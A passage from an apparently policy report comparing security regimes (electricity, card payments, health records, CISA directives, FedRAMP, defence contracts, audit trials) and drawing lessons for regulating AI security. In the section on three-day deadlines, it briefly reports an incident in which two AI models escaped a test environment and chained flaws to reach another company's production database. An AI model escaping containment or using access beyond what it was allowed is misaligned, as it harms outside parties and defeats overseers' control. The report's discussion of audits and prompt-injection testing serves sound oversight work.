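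NERC itself asked Congress for enforcement powers, which it received in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. Since June 2007 NERC has written standards that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves and can enforce with fines. The commission approved the first set of cybersecurity standards in January 2008. These approvals gave the industry's technical knowledge the force of law, but the standards could still be weaker than the best available advice. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2019 review in which GAO found that the electricity standards did not fully cover NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

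Visa, Mastercard and other payment card networks agreed on a common data security standard in December 2004 without needing a statute. It has twelve requirements for any business that handles card data. A merchant that struggles to meet a requirement may use another method if it can show that the method achieves the same objective. Large merchants hire outside assessors, smaller ones mostly fill in questionnaires, and automated scans check their networks for weaknesses. Verification was the weak point. A later test found that some of the scanners missed known flaws and merchants received certificates anyway.

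Electricity security rules have relied on government powers since 2005, but card networks rely on contracts, so Mitch and colleagues' view that both regimes relied on government powers describes card payments poorly. The networks can fine a merchant's bank, which passes the fine on to the merchant, and a merchant that loses the right to take cards may have to close. An AI consortium would have no comparable power over its members, though the few cloud companies that rent out computing power could perhaps write security terms into their contracts with developers.

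The card industry also published five new versions of its standard between 2010 and 2018, while DHS did not revise its chemical guidance. The industry's members lose money to fraud every year, which probably gave them a reason to revise that DHS did not have.

### Health records and the shortage of inspectors

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to set national standards for patients' data. Its security rule became binding in April 2005 and combines fixed requirements with duties that depend on each organisation's analysis of its risks. HIPAA covers more than a million providers, insurers and related firms. At first HHS mostly relied on their self-assessments. When it began to audit a sample, it found widespread noncompliance, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records.

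HHS has run only two rounds of HIPAA audits, in 2012 and in 2016 and 2017, according to the HIPAA Journal. The second covered 166 providers and insurers and 41 of their business partners, according to *OCR Says HIPAA Audits Will Resume*, an article by the law firm Foley & Lardner. That is about one in every 5,000 covered organisations. The department's inspector general found in *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (November 2024) that the auditors had checked 8 of the 180 requirements. Only two of the eight came from the security rule, and both were administrative. None concerned technical safeguards such as encryption, so a hospital could have passed even if hackers could easily reach its patient records.

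Mitch and colleagues report that the number of HHS investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to 60 at one point, or one for every 16,000 or more organisations. Over the last five of those years, reported breaches of more than 500 records rose by 102%, and those involving hacking by 239%, according to Medical Economics' *How health care providers can stay compliant with HIPAA audit changes*. These figures show that HHS checked less as the danger grew, but they do not prove that the loss of staff caused the breaches. Criminals attacked far more organisations of every kind in those years, and inspectors might have stopped only a small share of the attacks.

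### Prescriptive and outcome-based rules

A prescriptive rule tells firms what to do. NERC's standards, for example, require utilities to check for relevant software patches at least every 35 days. An outcome-based rule sets the result and leaves the method open. Mitch and colleagues illustrate the difference with a university that keeps dangerous chemicals for research. A rule requiring a fence suits a factory but makes little sense on an open campus, where locks on a few buildings would do more. Their interviewees disagreed about which form works better. One security manager found the fixed rules for classified contracts easy to understand and follow. Others thought prescriptive rules too rigid, and a security expert warned that they encourage box-ticking.

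The choice also moves the delay from one stage to another. An agency can agree on goals quickly, as DHS did in six months, but its staff must then judge every firm's plan, and two inspectors may judge differently. A prescriptive rule takes longer to write because the drafters must argue over each method, but an auditor or a scanner can check compliance quickly. Congress tried to combine the two in 2014, when it let lower-risk chemical sites skip the usual review if they adopted a fixed list of measures. Hardly any sites did. By then DHS had sped up the usual review, and sites found the list too strict.

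Outcome-based rules also require firms to have expertise. Small health providers told auditors that they struggled with the risk analyses HIPAA requires because they had few experts and found the rules complicated. The usual remedy is to combine outcome-based and prescriptive rules, as most of the regimes in RAND's study do.

Combining several sets of security rules can create duplicate work, however. The *Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization RFI Summary* (2024), from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, reports complaints from many companies and trade groups that complying with several regimes aimed at the same risk had reduced what they spent on security itself. An industry panel convened by the Government Accountability Office later described similar duplication. Both groups have an interest in lighter rules, and neither source measured the loss. But the effect is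 plausible, because a security team that has to fill in several questionnaires about the same password policy has less time to fix security problems.

### RAND's four elements

Mitch and colleagues concluded that a regime works only if it has clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, a means of enforcement, and an overseer with enough authority, staff and expertise. They found that where one of these is weak, fewer firms comply and more gaps remain.

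The electricity industry had security requirements without enforcement until 2005. Health regulators can impose fines and publish a list of large breaches, known in the industry as the "wall of shame", but they lack the staff to find most violations before a breach. The chemical programme had legal powers and money but could not hire enough people with the right skills. Enforcement mattered more as a threat than as a routine, since overseers in most of the five regimes gave firms time to correct faults and punished only serious or repeated violations.

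This is a weak test, though, because the researchers drew the four elements from the same regimes. After any failure, an investigator can usually find one element that was weaker than it should have been. All the regimes also had all four elements to some degree, so none shows what happens when one is missing. The elements would be more credible if someone used them to correctly predict which new regime would struggle.

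The chemical programme's lapse shows that a regime with staff, goals, inspections and penalties can still end overnight if its authority has an expiry date, a risk the four elements understate. The nuclear and electricity regimes rest on permanent statutes. Supporters of an AI law may be tempted to accept an expiry date in return for votes, but the law could then lapse as the chemical programme did if one senator objected to renewing it.

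The sample also leaves out failed attempts, because every regime in it came into force. In 2023, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency told states to inspect the cybersecurity of water systems, then withdrew the instruction within months after several states sued. The cases also differ in too many ways to show how much each difference matters. Nuclear plants get deeper checks than hospitals, but there are only a few dozen plants, each needs a licence, and a failure could be catastrophic.

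A few cases can still refute a general claim. The 2009 chemical guidance counts against the claim that outcome-based rules stay up to date on their own, and the electricity industry before 2005 counts against the claim that a shared interest is enough to make firms follow voluntary standards. Estimating how often such failures happen would take data on many more regimes and on the security of the firms under them.

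### How AI differs

AI changes much faster than chemical plants. If AI security guidance were as old today as the chemical guidance was when GAO criticised it, it would date from 2015, about seven years before anyone used the term "prompt injection". A law on AI security could set lasting goals, such as preventing the theft of model weights, and leave the list of methods to a separate document with a fixed review date. The card industry's record suggests that such a list can change every two years or so if the people who write it bear the losses. The NRC's 2002 orders are the better precedent for emergencies, but they depended on licences that AI developers do not need.

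There are also very few frontier developers. DHS's queue formed because thousands of sites each needed a plan reviewed, while six companies signed the White House Accord. An AI regulator could review each company's plan, return after each major model and attempt to break in, as the NRC's mock attackers do. Finding enough staff would be less of a problem than finding staff with the right skills. DHS had plenty of inspectors but only two cyber analysts, and the government already struggles to keep people who can test advanced models. A regulator overseeing so few companies may also come to depend on them for expertise.

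Organisations that only use AI are far more numerous, and they are more like the health sector. Hospitals, banks and shops run agents on their own systems, and no agency could read a security plan from each of them. A short prescriptive baseline would be easier to check, using automated scans and random audits that cover the technical controls. The checks would still need funding that grows with the number of organisations. The NRC recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, whereas the health investigators depended largely on money from Congress, and their numbers fell while their work increased.

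## Measured effects of federal orders, purchasing rules and legal protection

The federal government has more power over its own agencies than over hospitals or power companies, and it can see more of the agencies' systems. Since 2015 DHS, whose cyber division became CISA in 2018, has issued binding operational directives (BODs) that civilian agencies must follow. For some directives, it has scanned agencies' internet-facing systems to check compliance. Because of those scans, the effects of the directives are better documented than those of purchasing rules, and far better than those of laws that protect firms for following a standard.

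### Scans and self-reports

GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020) reviewed the five directives below.

| Directive | What agencies had to do | Deadline | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOD 15-01, May 2015 | Fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems | 30 days | DHS, by scanning | 58% on time in the first year, then 87%, 85% and 61% |
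| BOD 16-02, September 2016 | Secure vulnerable network devices | 45 days | Agencies themselves | About half done in six months, all reported done by October 2018 |
| BOD 17-01, September 2017 | Find and remove Kaspersky software | Start removal within 90 days | Agencies themselves | All reported done by April 2018 |
| BOD 18-01, October 2017 | Secure email and websites | 90 days to a year | DHS, by scanning | 83–99% done on each requirement, but only 7% of agencies met them all |
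| BOD 18-02, May 2018 | Open the most important systems to DHS assessors and fix major weaknesses | 30 days after each assessment | DHS found the weaknesses, agencies reported the repairs | DHS finished 61 of 142 assessments in one year and 73 of 142 in the next |

Before the first directive, agencies had no deadline for patching critical flaws. The median repair took 16 days in the directive's first year and 6 in its second. GAO gives no figures for the year before the directive, so the full effect may have been larger than this 10-day drop.

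DHS officials blamed the fourth-year drop in on-time repairs to 61% on a 35-day government shutdown, but that probably explains only part of it. The shutdown could directly delay repairs only for flaws that DHS found during it or in the 30 days before, a period equal to 18% of a year. If flaws turned up evenly and agencies fixed none of those in time, the rate would have fallen from 85% to about 70%. A backlog after the offices reopened may account for some of the remaining drop.

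Self-reports were less reliable. Two of the 12 agencies that GAO examined closely could not show that they had secured their network devices, although DHS had reported that every agency had finished. CISA told GAO that its scans could not detect devices inside agency networks and that it lacked the staff to check by hand. The deepest checks, in which DHS assessors probed an agency's most important systems, were also the slowest. The assessors found 196 major or critical weaknesses in 134 assessments.

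DHS sometimes drafted directives in a hurry. NIST officials told GAO that DHS often consulted them only a week or two before issuing one, and did not always use their comments. The General Services Administration, which runs much federal purchasing, said nobody had consulted it about vendors before the email directive. More than 50 agencies turned out to depend on email vendors that would not let them switch off an outdated cipher, and DHS had to grant an exception seven months after the deadline. Earlier consultation might well have caught the problem.

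### Email authentication

The email directive, BOD 18-01, gave agencies a year to set the DMARC policy for every domain to "reject". DMARC is a record that an organisation publishes for its internet domain. Other mail servers use it to decide whether to deliver, quarantine or reject messages that claim to come from the domain but fail an identity check. Because the record is public, anyone can check whether an agency has complied.

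Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* (2018) reports the email security company Agari's count of federal domains. Fewer than 10% had a reject policy when DHS issued the directive, and 74% had one at the deadline. *Federal compliance with email authentication directive continues to grow* (2018), from the rival vendor Valimail, put compliance at 57% in the same week, up from 50% at the start of the month. Agari's figure comes to 851 domains and Valimail's to about 750, so the companies must have judged compliance differently as well as counted different totals. Both had a product to sell, but even the lower figure is a large increase for one year.

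Large companies, which had no such order, did much less. Agari found that 67% of the Fortune 500 had published no DMARC policy, according to MediaPost's *Most Executive Branch Domains Now Employ DMARC*. The same count gives a reason to discount part of the federal success. Although 52% of executive-branch domains had a reject policy by then, two-thirds of those sent no email, so rejecting forgeries could not disrupt anyone's work. Only about 18% of all executive-branch domains both sent email and rejected forgeries. Protecting an idle domain is still worthwhile, because a forger can use its name.

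The 7% in GAO's table looks much worse than these figures because an agency failed if it missed even one requirement on one domain. One of the 12 agencies had 262 email domains and 2,848 web hosts. Between October 2018 and May 2019, three agencies reached full compliance and three others fell out of it, partly because scans pick up each new website an agency opens. A one-off audit would have missed those three lapses.

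### Known exploited vulnerabilities

BOD 22-01, from November 2021, covered software flaws that attackers were already using, which CISA lists in a public catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs). A flaw qualifies if it has an entry in the public CVE index of software flaws, there is evidence of attacks, and a fix exists. Agencies had a fixed time to repair each listed flaw, most often three weeks. They had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, as SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes.

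Two years later a CISA official, Eric Goldstein, told Congress that agencies had fixed more than 12 million instances of these flaws. The share still exposed after 45 days had fallen by 72%, according to The Record's *CISA*. SecurityWeek reported a 31% fall for local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, which the directive did not bind. If agencies would otherwise have improved at that slower rate, the directive left their share of long-exposed flaws 59% lower than it would have been. This estimate is rough because the two groups may have started at very different levels.

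*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) provides a more independent comparison, made for Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security by scanning the internet. Federal agencies fixed 63% more of the flaws by CISA's deadlines than other organisations did, a gap of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 54% on time and other organisations 34%. Bitsight could detect only about a fifth of the flaws in the catalogue, and only on internet-facing systems. Edwards also found that larger organisations repair flaws faster. Federal agencies tend to be large, so some of the gap may be due to their size rather than the directive.

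CISA's *Securing Federal Networks* credits agencies with fixing 99% of the internet-facing exploited flaws that CISA had identified since fiscal 2021. This is compatible with the 54% because the 99% includes late repairs, which can still give attackers weeks to exploit a flaw.

### Spillover to other organisations

CISA (2021) also meant BOD 22-01 as a message to organisations across the country, and some of them sped up their repairs. Critical infrastructure organisations that volunteered for CISA's scanning service cut their average repair time from 60 days to 30 in two years, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Membership nearly doubled over the same period, to 7,791, so quicker newcomers could have lowered the average. Members also got regular reports on their own flaws, which may have helped more than the example of the federal agencies.

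Bitsight's data cover a much broader group. Organisations took a median of 174 days to fix flaws in the catalogue and 621 days to fix other flaws. But flaws in the catalogue are twice as likely to be rated critical, and people fix critical flaws sooner anyway. When Edwards compared flaws of equal severity, organisations still fixed catalogued flaws 2.6 times faster if they were critical and 1.8 times faster if they were high, but medium flaws showed almost no difference. If listing alone made firms act faster, it should have sped up repairs of medium flaws too. News of attacks on the worst flaws probably explains much of the faster repair.

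Any spillover has not kept up with the number of flaws. Organisations fully repaired 26% of the catalogued flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median repair took 43 days instead of 32, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) cites figures from the scanning company Qualys showing that instances of these flaws rose from 296 million to 527 million. If Verizon's percentages apply to those totals, organisations closed about 137 million instances, 22% more than the year before, even though they repaired a smaller share. The data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws.

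### Three-day deadlines

CISA (2026) replaced this approach on 10 June 2026 with BOD 26-04, which requires agencies to fix dangerous flaws faster and lets them put off the rest. It has four tests: whether the system is open to the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it gives them control of the system. Agencies must fix a flaw that meets all four within three days and check whether anyone has already broken in. CISA gave AI as one reason for the change, because it shortens the time between a flaw's discovery and its use in attacks, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

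At one large agency that CISA analysed, 1% of flaws fell under the three-day deadline, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. That suggests a fairly light workload, but Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the new timelines, so there are no results yet.

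The older evidence supports Beardsley. *Speedrunning the Maze*, a study of seven years of patching records at one large organisation, found that staff finished patching within 48 hours in 16% of cases, within a week in 32% and within three weeks in 62%. Sistany reports that 60% to 70% of catalogued flaws are still open after seven days, however mature the organisation's security. But those organisations were not working to a three-day limit on a very short list, and CISA is relying mainly on a shorter list.

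Deferral is also risky because CISA's tests apply to one flaw at a time, while attackers can combine several. Sistany describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which two of its models escaped a test environment through an unknown flaw, then combined other flaws to reach a production database at another company, Hugging Face.

### What a directive on AI would need

These directives would work well for the ordinary software around AI systems. In May 2025 CISA added a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, to its catalogue, and agencies could patch Langflow like any other program. Prompt injection does not fit the catalogue's criteria, because it often has no single flaw to list and no patch that removes it, so an agency could not report it as fixed.

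Sistany argues that a regulator can control a decision only if it can see the information behind it. CISA could enforce its deadlines because it kept the list of flaws and could scan for many of them. But it cannot see from outside which files an agency's AI agent may open. A directive on AI agents would therefore first have to make agencies record each agent's permissions in a form CISA can read. Otherwise, agencies would assess their own compliance, as they did under the network-device order.

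A target for repairs can also discourage people from looking for problems. An organisation can raise the share of known flaws it has fixed by fixing more or by searching less. Sistany proposes publishing the share together with the scope of the scans behind it. The equivalent for AI would be to report the number and kind of attacks that testers tried, because a team that tries ten easy attacks will find fewer failures than one that tries a thousand.

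### Cloud services and FedRAMP

CISA has no power over the cloud companies that hold much of the agencies' data, but FedRAMP can withdraw its approval of their services. Six days after BOD 26-04 came out, FedRAMP (2026) extended the directive's approach to every approved provider. FedRAMP had planned to make its new rules on software flaws mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. It moved the start to 7 December 2026 and the end of the grace period to 7 March 2027, after which it will revoke the approval of any service that does not follow the rules.

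The order brought the date for those rules forward by almost ten months for the slowest providers, but it did not speed up the writing. FedRAMP had published a first version in August 2025 and tested it with providers between February and May 2026. A directive on AI agents issued today would have no tested text to bring forward.

FedRAMP also now requires more evidence. Most approved services relied on monthly scans, which it now considers insufficient. Providers must judge whether each flaw is reachable from the internet and, unless they have evidence otherwise, assume that attackers can automate an attack. They may reduce the danger of a flaw instead of removing it, for example by taking the system off the internet. Sistany would still count that flaw as unfixed, because the product the customer receives contains it.

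FedRAMP has long been slow and expensive. When GAO surveyed 24 agencies in 2019, 15 said they did not always use it, although policy already required them to. One of the 15 used 90 cloud services that had not gone through FedRAMP, and the other 14 used 157 between them. In 2024 GAO reported cost estimates from agencies and providers that ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions.

GSA, which houses FedRAMP, announced in the summer of 2025 that the programme had approved more than 100 services that fiscal year, about twice as many as the year before, and had cut the wait for its final review from over a year to about five weeks. Those gains came mostly from clearing the queue under the old process. The five-week figure also excludes the months a provider spends preparing, which account for much of the cost.

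FedRAMP 20x, the redesign that began in March 2025, is meant to shorten that preparation. Providers submit automated, machine-readable evidence on a set of security indicators instead of hundreds of pages describing their controls, and the pilot dropped the requirement to find an agency sponsor first. An automated check can run every day, but the provider usually builds and runs it, so the assurance behind a faster approval depends on how well the assessor reviews what the check measures. The published speed figures do not measure whether services approved this way suffer fewer breaches.

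In August 2025 FedRAMP moved conversational AI services to the front of its approval queue. Its approval covers the security of the cloud service around the model, such as encryption, access and patching, and gives an agency little assurance that the model will resist manipulation. The purchasing option that Mitch and colleagues proposed would have to add that assurance.

### Defence contractors

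The Pentagon has the clearest record of moving from self-attestation to outside checks. A contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, gave contractors that handle sensitive unclassified data until the end of 2017 to implement the 110 requirements in NIST's SP 800-171. Contractors attested to their own compliance, and from late 2020 they also had to report a score that starts at 110 and drops for each missing requirement, to a minimum of −203.

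A company's reported score can be far from the correct one. MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in January 2021. An outside consultant told it in July 2022 that the correct score was −142, but it did not update its record until June 2023, three months after federal investigators subpoenaed it. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the government's claims. Prosecutors pick bad cases, so the gap at a typical contractor is probably smaller.

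The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) brings in outside assessors. The Pentagon published its first version in January 2020, but the requirement did not start appearing in contracts until November 2025. The first year relied mainly on self-assessment. Under the rule, outside certification becomes a normal condition for contracts involving sensitive data from 10 November 2026. The Pentagon expects to finish the rollout in late 2028.

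Assessors may be the bottleneck. The Pentagon estimated that about 77,000 companies would need a certificate from an outside assessor, which lasts three years, but in late 2025 there were fewer than a hundred authorised assessment firms. Even a hundred firms would each have to finish about five assessments a week. The Pentagon put the cost for a small company at a little over $100,000 every three years, excluding the cost of the controls themselves, which it said contractors should have had since 2017.

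The deeper check has also delayed the move to a newer version of the standard. NIST published a third revision of SP 800-171 in May 2024, but CMMC still assesses companies against the second revision because assessors had trained on it and contractors had built their systems around it. Certifying companies this way would be much harder with an AI standard that changed every few months.

AI controls are also harder to assess. An assessor can check whether a company requires a second login factor, but can only estimate how often prompt injection will succeed. If 100 test attacks on an agent all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, and an agent that meets 1,000 such attacks a day could then fail about 30 times. This calculation assumes that real attackers use the same methods as the assessor and that the company does not change the model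 after the test.

### Buying AI

The rules for buying AI itself are newer and rest on two White House budget office memoranda from April 2025. M-25-21 requires agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that help decide matters such as benefits or safety, and to stop using any that fall short unless an official grants a waiver. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply. M-25-22 covers purchasing, and its requirements include contract terms that limit a vendor's use of government data to train its models. In March 2026 GSA proposed a standard contract clause on safeguarding AI systems.

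Congress went further on defence in the authorisation act for fiscal 2026, signed in December 2025, which directs the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and add it to its acquisition rules. The framework could eventually cover model weights and training data, which CMMC was not designed to protect. However, CMMC took almost six years to go from its first version to use in contracts.

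There is little evidence so far that any of these rules has changed how vendors protect their AI, and agencies are poorly equipped to gather it. According to the Wilson Center, GAO found that four agencies, including GSA, did not systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases. An agency that doesn't record which contract terms vendors refused, or what went wrong after delivery, cannot tell the next buyer whether a clause worked. GSA has also made more AI available to agencies by negotiating government-wide deals with AI companies and opening its own platform for trying their models.

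Purchasing rules can also change which companies bid. The Wilson Center points out that startups may raise money twice in the time it takes a newcomer to win one federal contract. If a demanding security clause drives small firms away, the remaining vendors will look more secure on average even if none of them has improved. A fair measurement would follow the same vendors before and after the clause takes effect.

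### Safe harbours

In 2018, Ohio became the first state to reward firms for following a security standard. A company sued after a data breach can defend itself against claims that it failed to take reasonable care by showing that it had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. The law names several, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-53 and the ISO 27000 family, and gives companies a year to update their programmes when a framework changes. Utah, Connecticut, Iowa and others have since passed similar laws, some of which protect only against punitive damages.

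There is little hard evidence that state laws giving firms a legal defence after a breach have changed firms' behaviour. Firms claim the defence in court, without registering for it beforehand. Most such cases settle or end on other grounds, so few judges have had to decide what "reasonably conforms" means. A company with customers in many states also gains little from a defence that applies in one. Researchers could use external scans like Bitsight's to compare Ohio firms with similar firms in Indiana before and after Ohio's 2018 law, though the scans would miss the policies and training that the law also rewards.

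The Ohio law slightly discourages token programmes because it bases its requirements on a company's size and the sensitivity of its data.

Texas has applied the idea to AI in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026. The act bans certain uses, such as building AI to encourage self-harm, and only the state's attorney general can bring a case. A company that finds its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's AI risk framework for generative AI or a similar one. The defence is hard to rely on because two firms with very different safeguards could both plausibly claim to comply with a framework this flexible.

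Colorado's 2024 AI act offered a comparable defence to firms that followed the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 while they argued over how to rewrite it, so its effect on firms' behaviour cannot yet be measured. The delay may have discouraged firms that had prepared early for duties that kept changing.

### Insurance

Insurers can reward security without a statute by asking applicants about their controls and refusing cover or charging more when those controls are weak. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many began to require a second login factor. Its use spread, but government advice, customers and the attacks also encouraged this, so it is hard to say how much insurers contributed.

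Insurers also tend to rely on what applicants tell them until somebody makes a claim. In 2022 Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack. The insurer alleged that the company had said it required a second login factor for remote access and administrators, but had used one only for its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. Firms that hear of such cases have a reason to answer truthfully, but Travelers had collected its premium without knowing how weak the controls were.

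Some insurers have started to withdraw from covering AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Insurers need a record of losses to decide which controls deserve a discount, and for AI agents that record is short. Until it grows, a developer's premium may barely change when it improves its controls.

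## Controlled tests of audits, certificates and security controls

A certificate helps a buyer only if an insecure firm would probably have failed the check. Researchers have tested this by submitting systems with known faults, and by randomly varying auditors' terms of work and comparing the results. The best of these studies concern online shops, factories and small businesses, so applying their findings to AI requires some caution.

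### Certificates for a shop with planted flaws

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested the card industry's automated scans by building an online shop with 35 planted flaws. A scanner could detect 29 of them over the internet, and the industry's rules required a merchant to fix 26 of those before receiving a certificate.

The researchers signed up with six scanning companies as an ordinary merchant would. They fixed only the flaws that each company required them to fix, scanned again, and counted the flaws that remained once the shop had passed. Fixing one flaw sometimes removed another that the scanner had missed. Two of the companies used the same scanning system, so the table combines them.

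| Price of the service | On the industry's approved list | Flaws found, of 29 | Found but excused | Left in the certified shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 0 | 7 |
| $2,995 and $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 7 | 18 |
| $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 3 | 15 |
| $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 7 | 20 |
| $67 a month | No | 7 | 4 | About 25 |

All six companies certified a shop that still sent login details over an unencrypted connection. They all missed one of the most dangerous flaws on the list, which let an attacker get in by typing database commands into the login forms. All six noticed that the shop's database was open to the internet, which should have been an automatic failure, but only two demanded a fix.

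Six companies are too few to estimate an average for the 97 on the approved list at the time. Still, a company has to pass a supervised test to get on that list, and passing evidently did not ensure that it would enforce the rules on paying customers. The study also covered only remote scans, which can verify little of the questionnaire that smaller merchants fill in. A scanner could check the answers to 31 of the 340 questions in the longest version of the questionnaire.

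Rahaman and colleagues then ran a gentler scan of their own on 1,203 real websites that took card payments, and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification. Much of that figure comes from the 63% of sites that loaded programs from other companies' servers without checking that nobody had altered them. But 43% had two or more disqualifying flaws, so at least that many would have failed even if the rules had ignored this one. The researchers could not confirm that each site had passed a certification scan, but assumed so because banks require it. If some sites had not passed, the banks were not enforcing the requirement.

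The card industry's security council told the researchers that it keeps changing its test for scanning companies so that they cannot learn the answers, and that it warns or removes companies after complaints. But customers have little reason to complain about a scanning company that lets them pass, and a strict company may lose business to a lenient one.

### Auditors' pay in Gujarat

Human auditors face the same commercial pressure. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories must submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the state regulator, that changed these terms for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random.

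The old system had sensible rules for auditors. They needed technical qualifications and a fresh certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping the measurements.

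Duflo and colleagues sent independent engineers to measure the same pollutants soon after the auditors' visits. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that only 41% did. A plant that passed its audit therefore had at most a 44% chance of complying, compared with 41% for all plants. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, against 19% of the engineers' readings. If developers' risk scores had to stay below a published threshold, an AI regulator could look for similar bunching just under it.

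For the plants in the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. The engineers re-checked a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

False passes fell from 29% of readings to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new terms, so it is unlikely that the experiment had simply attracted more honest auditors.

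Pollution at the plants also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in water and mostly at the dirtiest plants. That estimate depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap those readings. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to gain from polluting less.

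The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But the bonus began for all the treated plants at once, so this evidence is weaker than the random comparison.

### Who chooses, pays and checks AI auditors

Under the White House Accord, developers will choose and pay their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the Accord's lack of rules on auditors a critical gap, because two developers could both meet the commitment with assessments of very different rigour.

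Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would probably get more work if accreditation were required. That does not make the criticism wrong. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial ties and independent quality review, but the developer would still pick and pay the assessor. Gujarat's auditors were already qualified and certified, and they filed false reports anyway. The FRONTIER Act would let the Department of Commerce revoke a verifier's licence, but Gujarat's regulator could also strike off auditors, and this did not prevent the false reports.

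The Gujarat design would need changes for frontier AI. A lottery works well with hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, but only six companies signed the Accord and few outsiders can test their models in depth. Paying from a common pool would be more practical. Developers could contribute in proportion to their spending, and a government agency or independent board could hire the evaluators, so that evaluators would not lose their next contract for reporting an unwelcome finding.

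Re-checks are also harder for AI models, because two teams attacking the same model may honestly get very different results, while two engineers who sample the same chimney within a few days should get similar readings. A second team could at least repeat a sample of the first team's recorded attacks and read its logs. That would expose invented or omitted tests, but it would not show which team had the better attacks.

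Paying auditors centrally would also do little without a regulator to act on their reports. In the year before the trial, Gujarat's regulator cut off water or power to about a tenth of the plants, so the plants had reason to fear an honest report. An AI developer that ignored a bad report under the Accord would not break any law.

### What five basic controls stop

Even an honest audit is only as useful as the controls it checks. Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme, is one of the best-studied short baselines of security controls. It covers five: firewalls, secure configuration, limits on access, protection against malware and prompt patching. The basic certificate is based on a self-assessment that a certifier reviews. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing.

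*Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, drew 200 software vulnerabilities at random from a public database and assessed whether the controls would have protected four small British firms against them. Of the 137 vulnerabilities that affected at least one firm, the controls would have fully dealt with 95 (69%) and partly dealt with 40 (29%). The controls would have done nothing about the other two, which came from flaws that nobody could repair. In 38 of the 40 partial cases, the firm depended on a supplier to release a patch.

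The researchers reviewed the firms' networks and settings and interviewed people there, but they did not run test attacks, because small firms cannot easily keep a test separate from their daily business. They assumed that the firms followed the guidance almost perfectly, and they left out phishing, dishonest or careless staff, and attackers who pick a specific target. Their study is therefore good evidence that the list, when followed, protects against common attacks from the internet, but it did not measure how well certified firms follow it.

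The British technology ministry's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (DSIT, 2024) overstates this result. It says the controls mitigate 99% of vulnerabilities that originate on the internet, but the published counts come close to that only if partly mitigated vulnerabilities are counted as fully mitigated, which gives 135 of 137 (95 plus 40). A later study, *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024), concluded that the controls stop most attacks early on but need support, such as back-ups, once an intruder has moved deeper into a network. It cites an earlier analysis, which found that the controls would have completely stopped 131 of 200 breaches.

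DSIT also cites a finding that organisations with the certificate made 80% fewer insurance claims in 2022 than others with the same policy. Unlike most studies of security controls, the comparison uses real losses, but the certificates were not assigned at random. Certified organisations said they would very probably have put the controls in place anyway. They also rated their worry about attacks at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among organisations that had never held a certificate, so they may have made fewer claims partly because they were already more careful.

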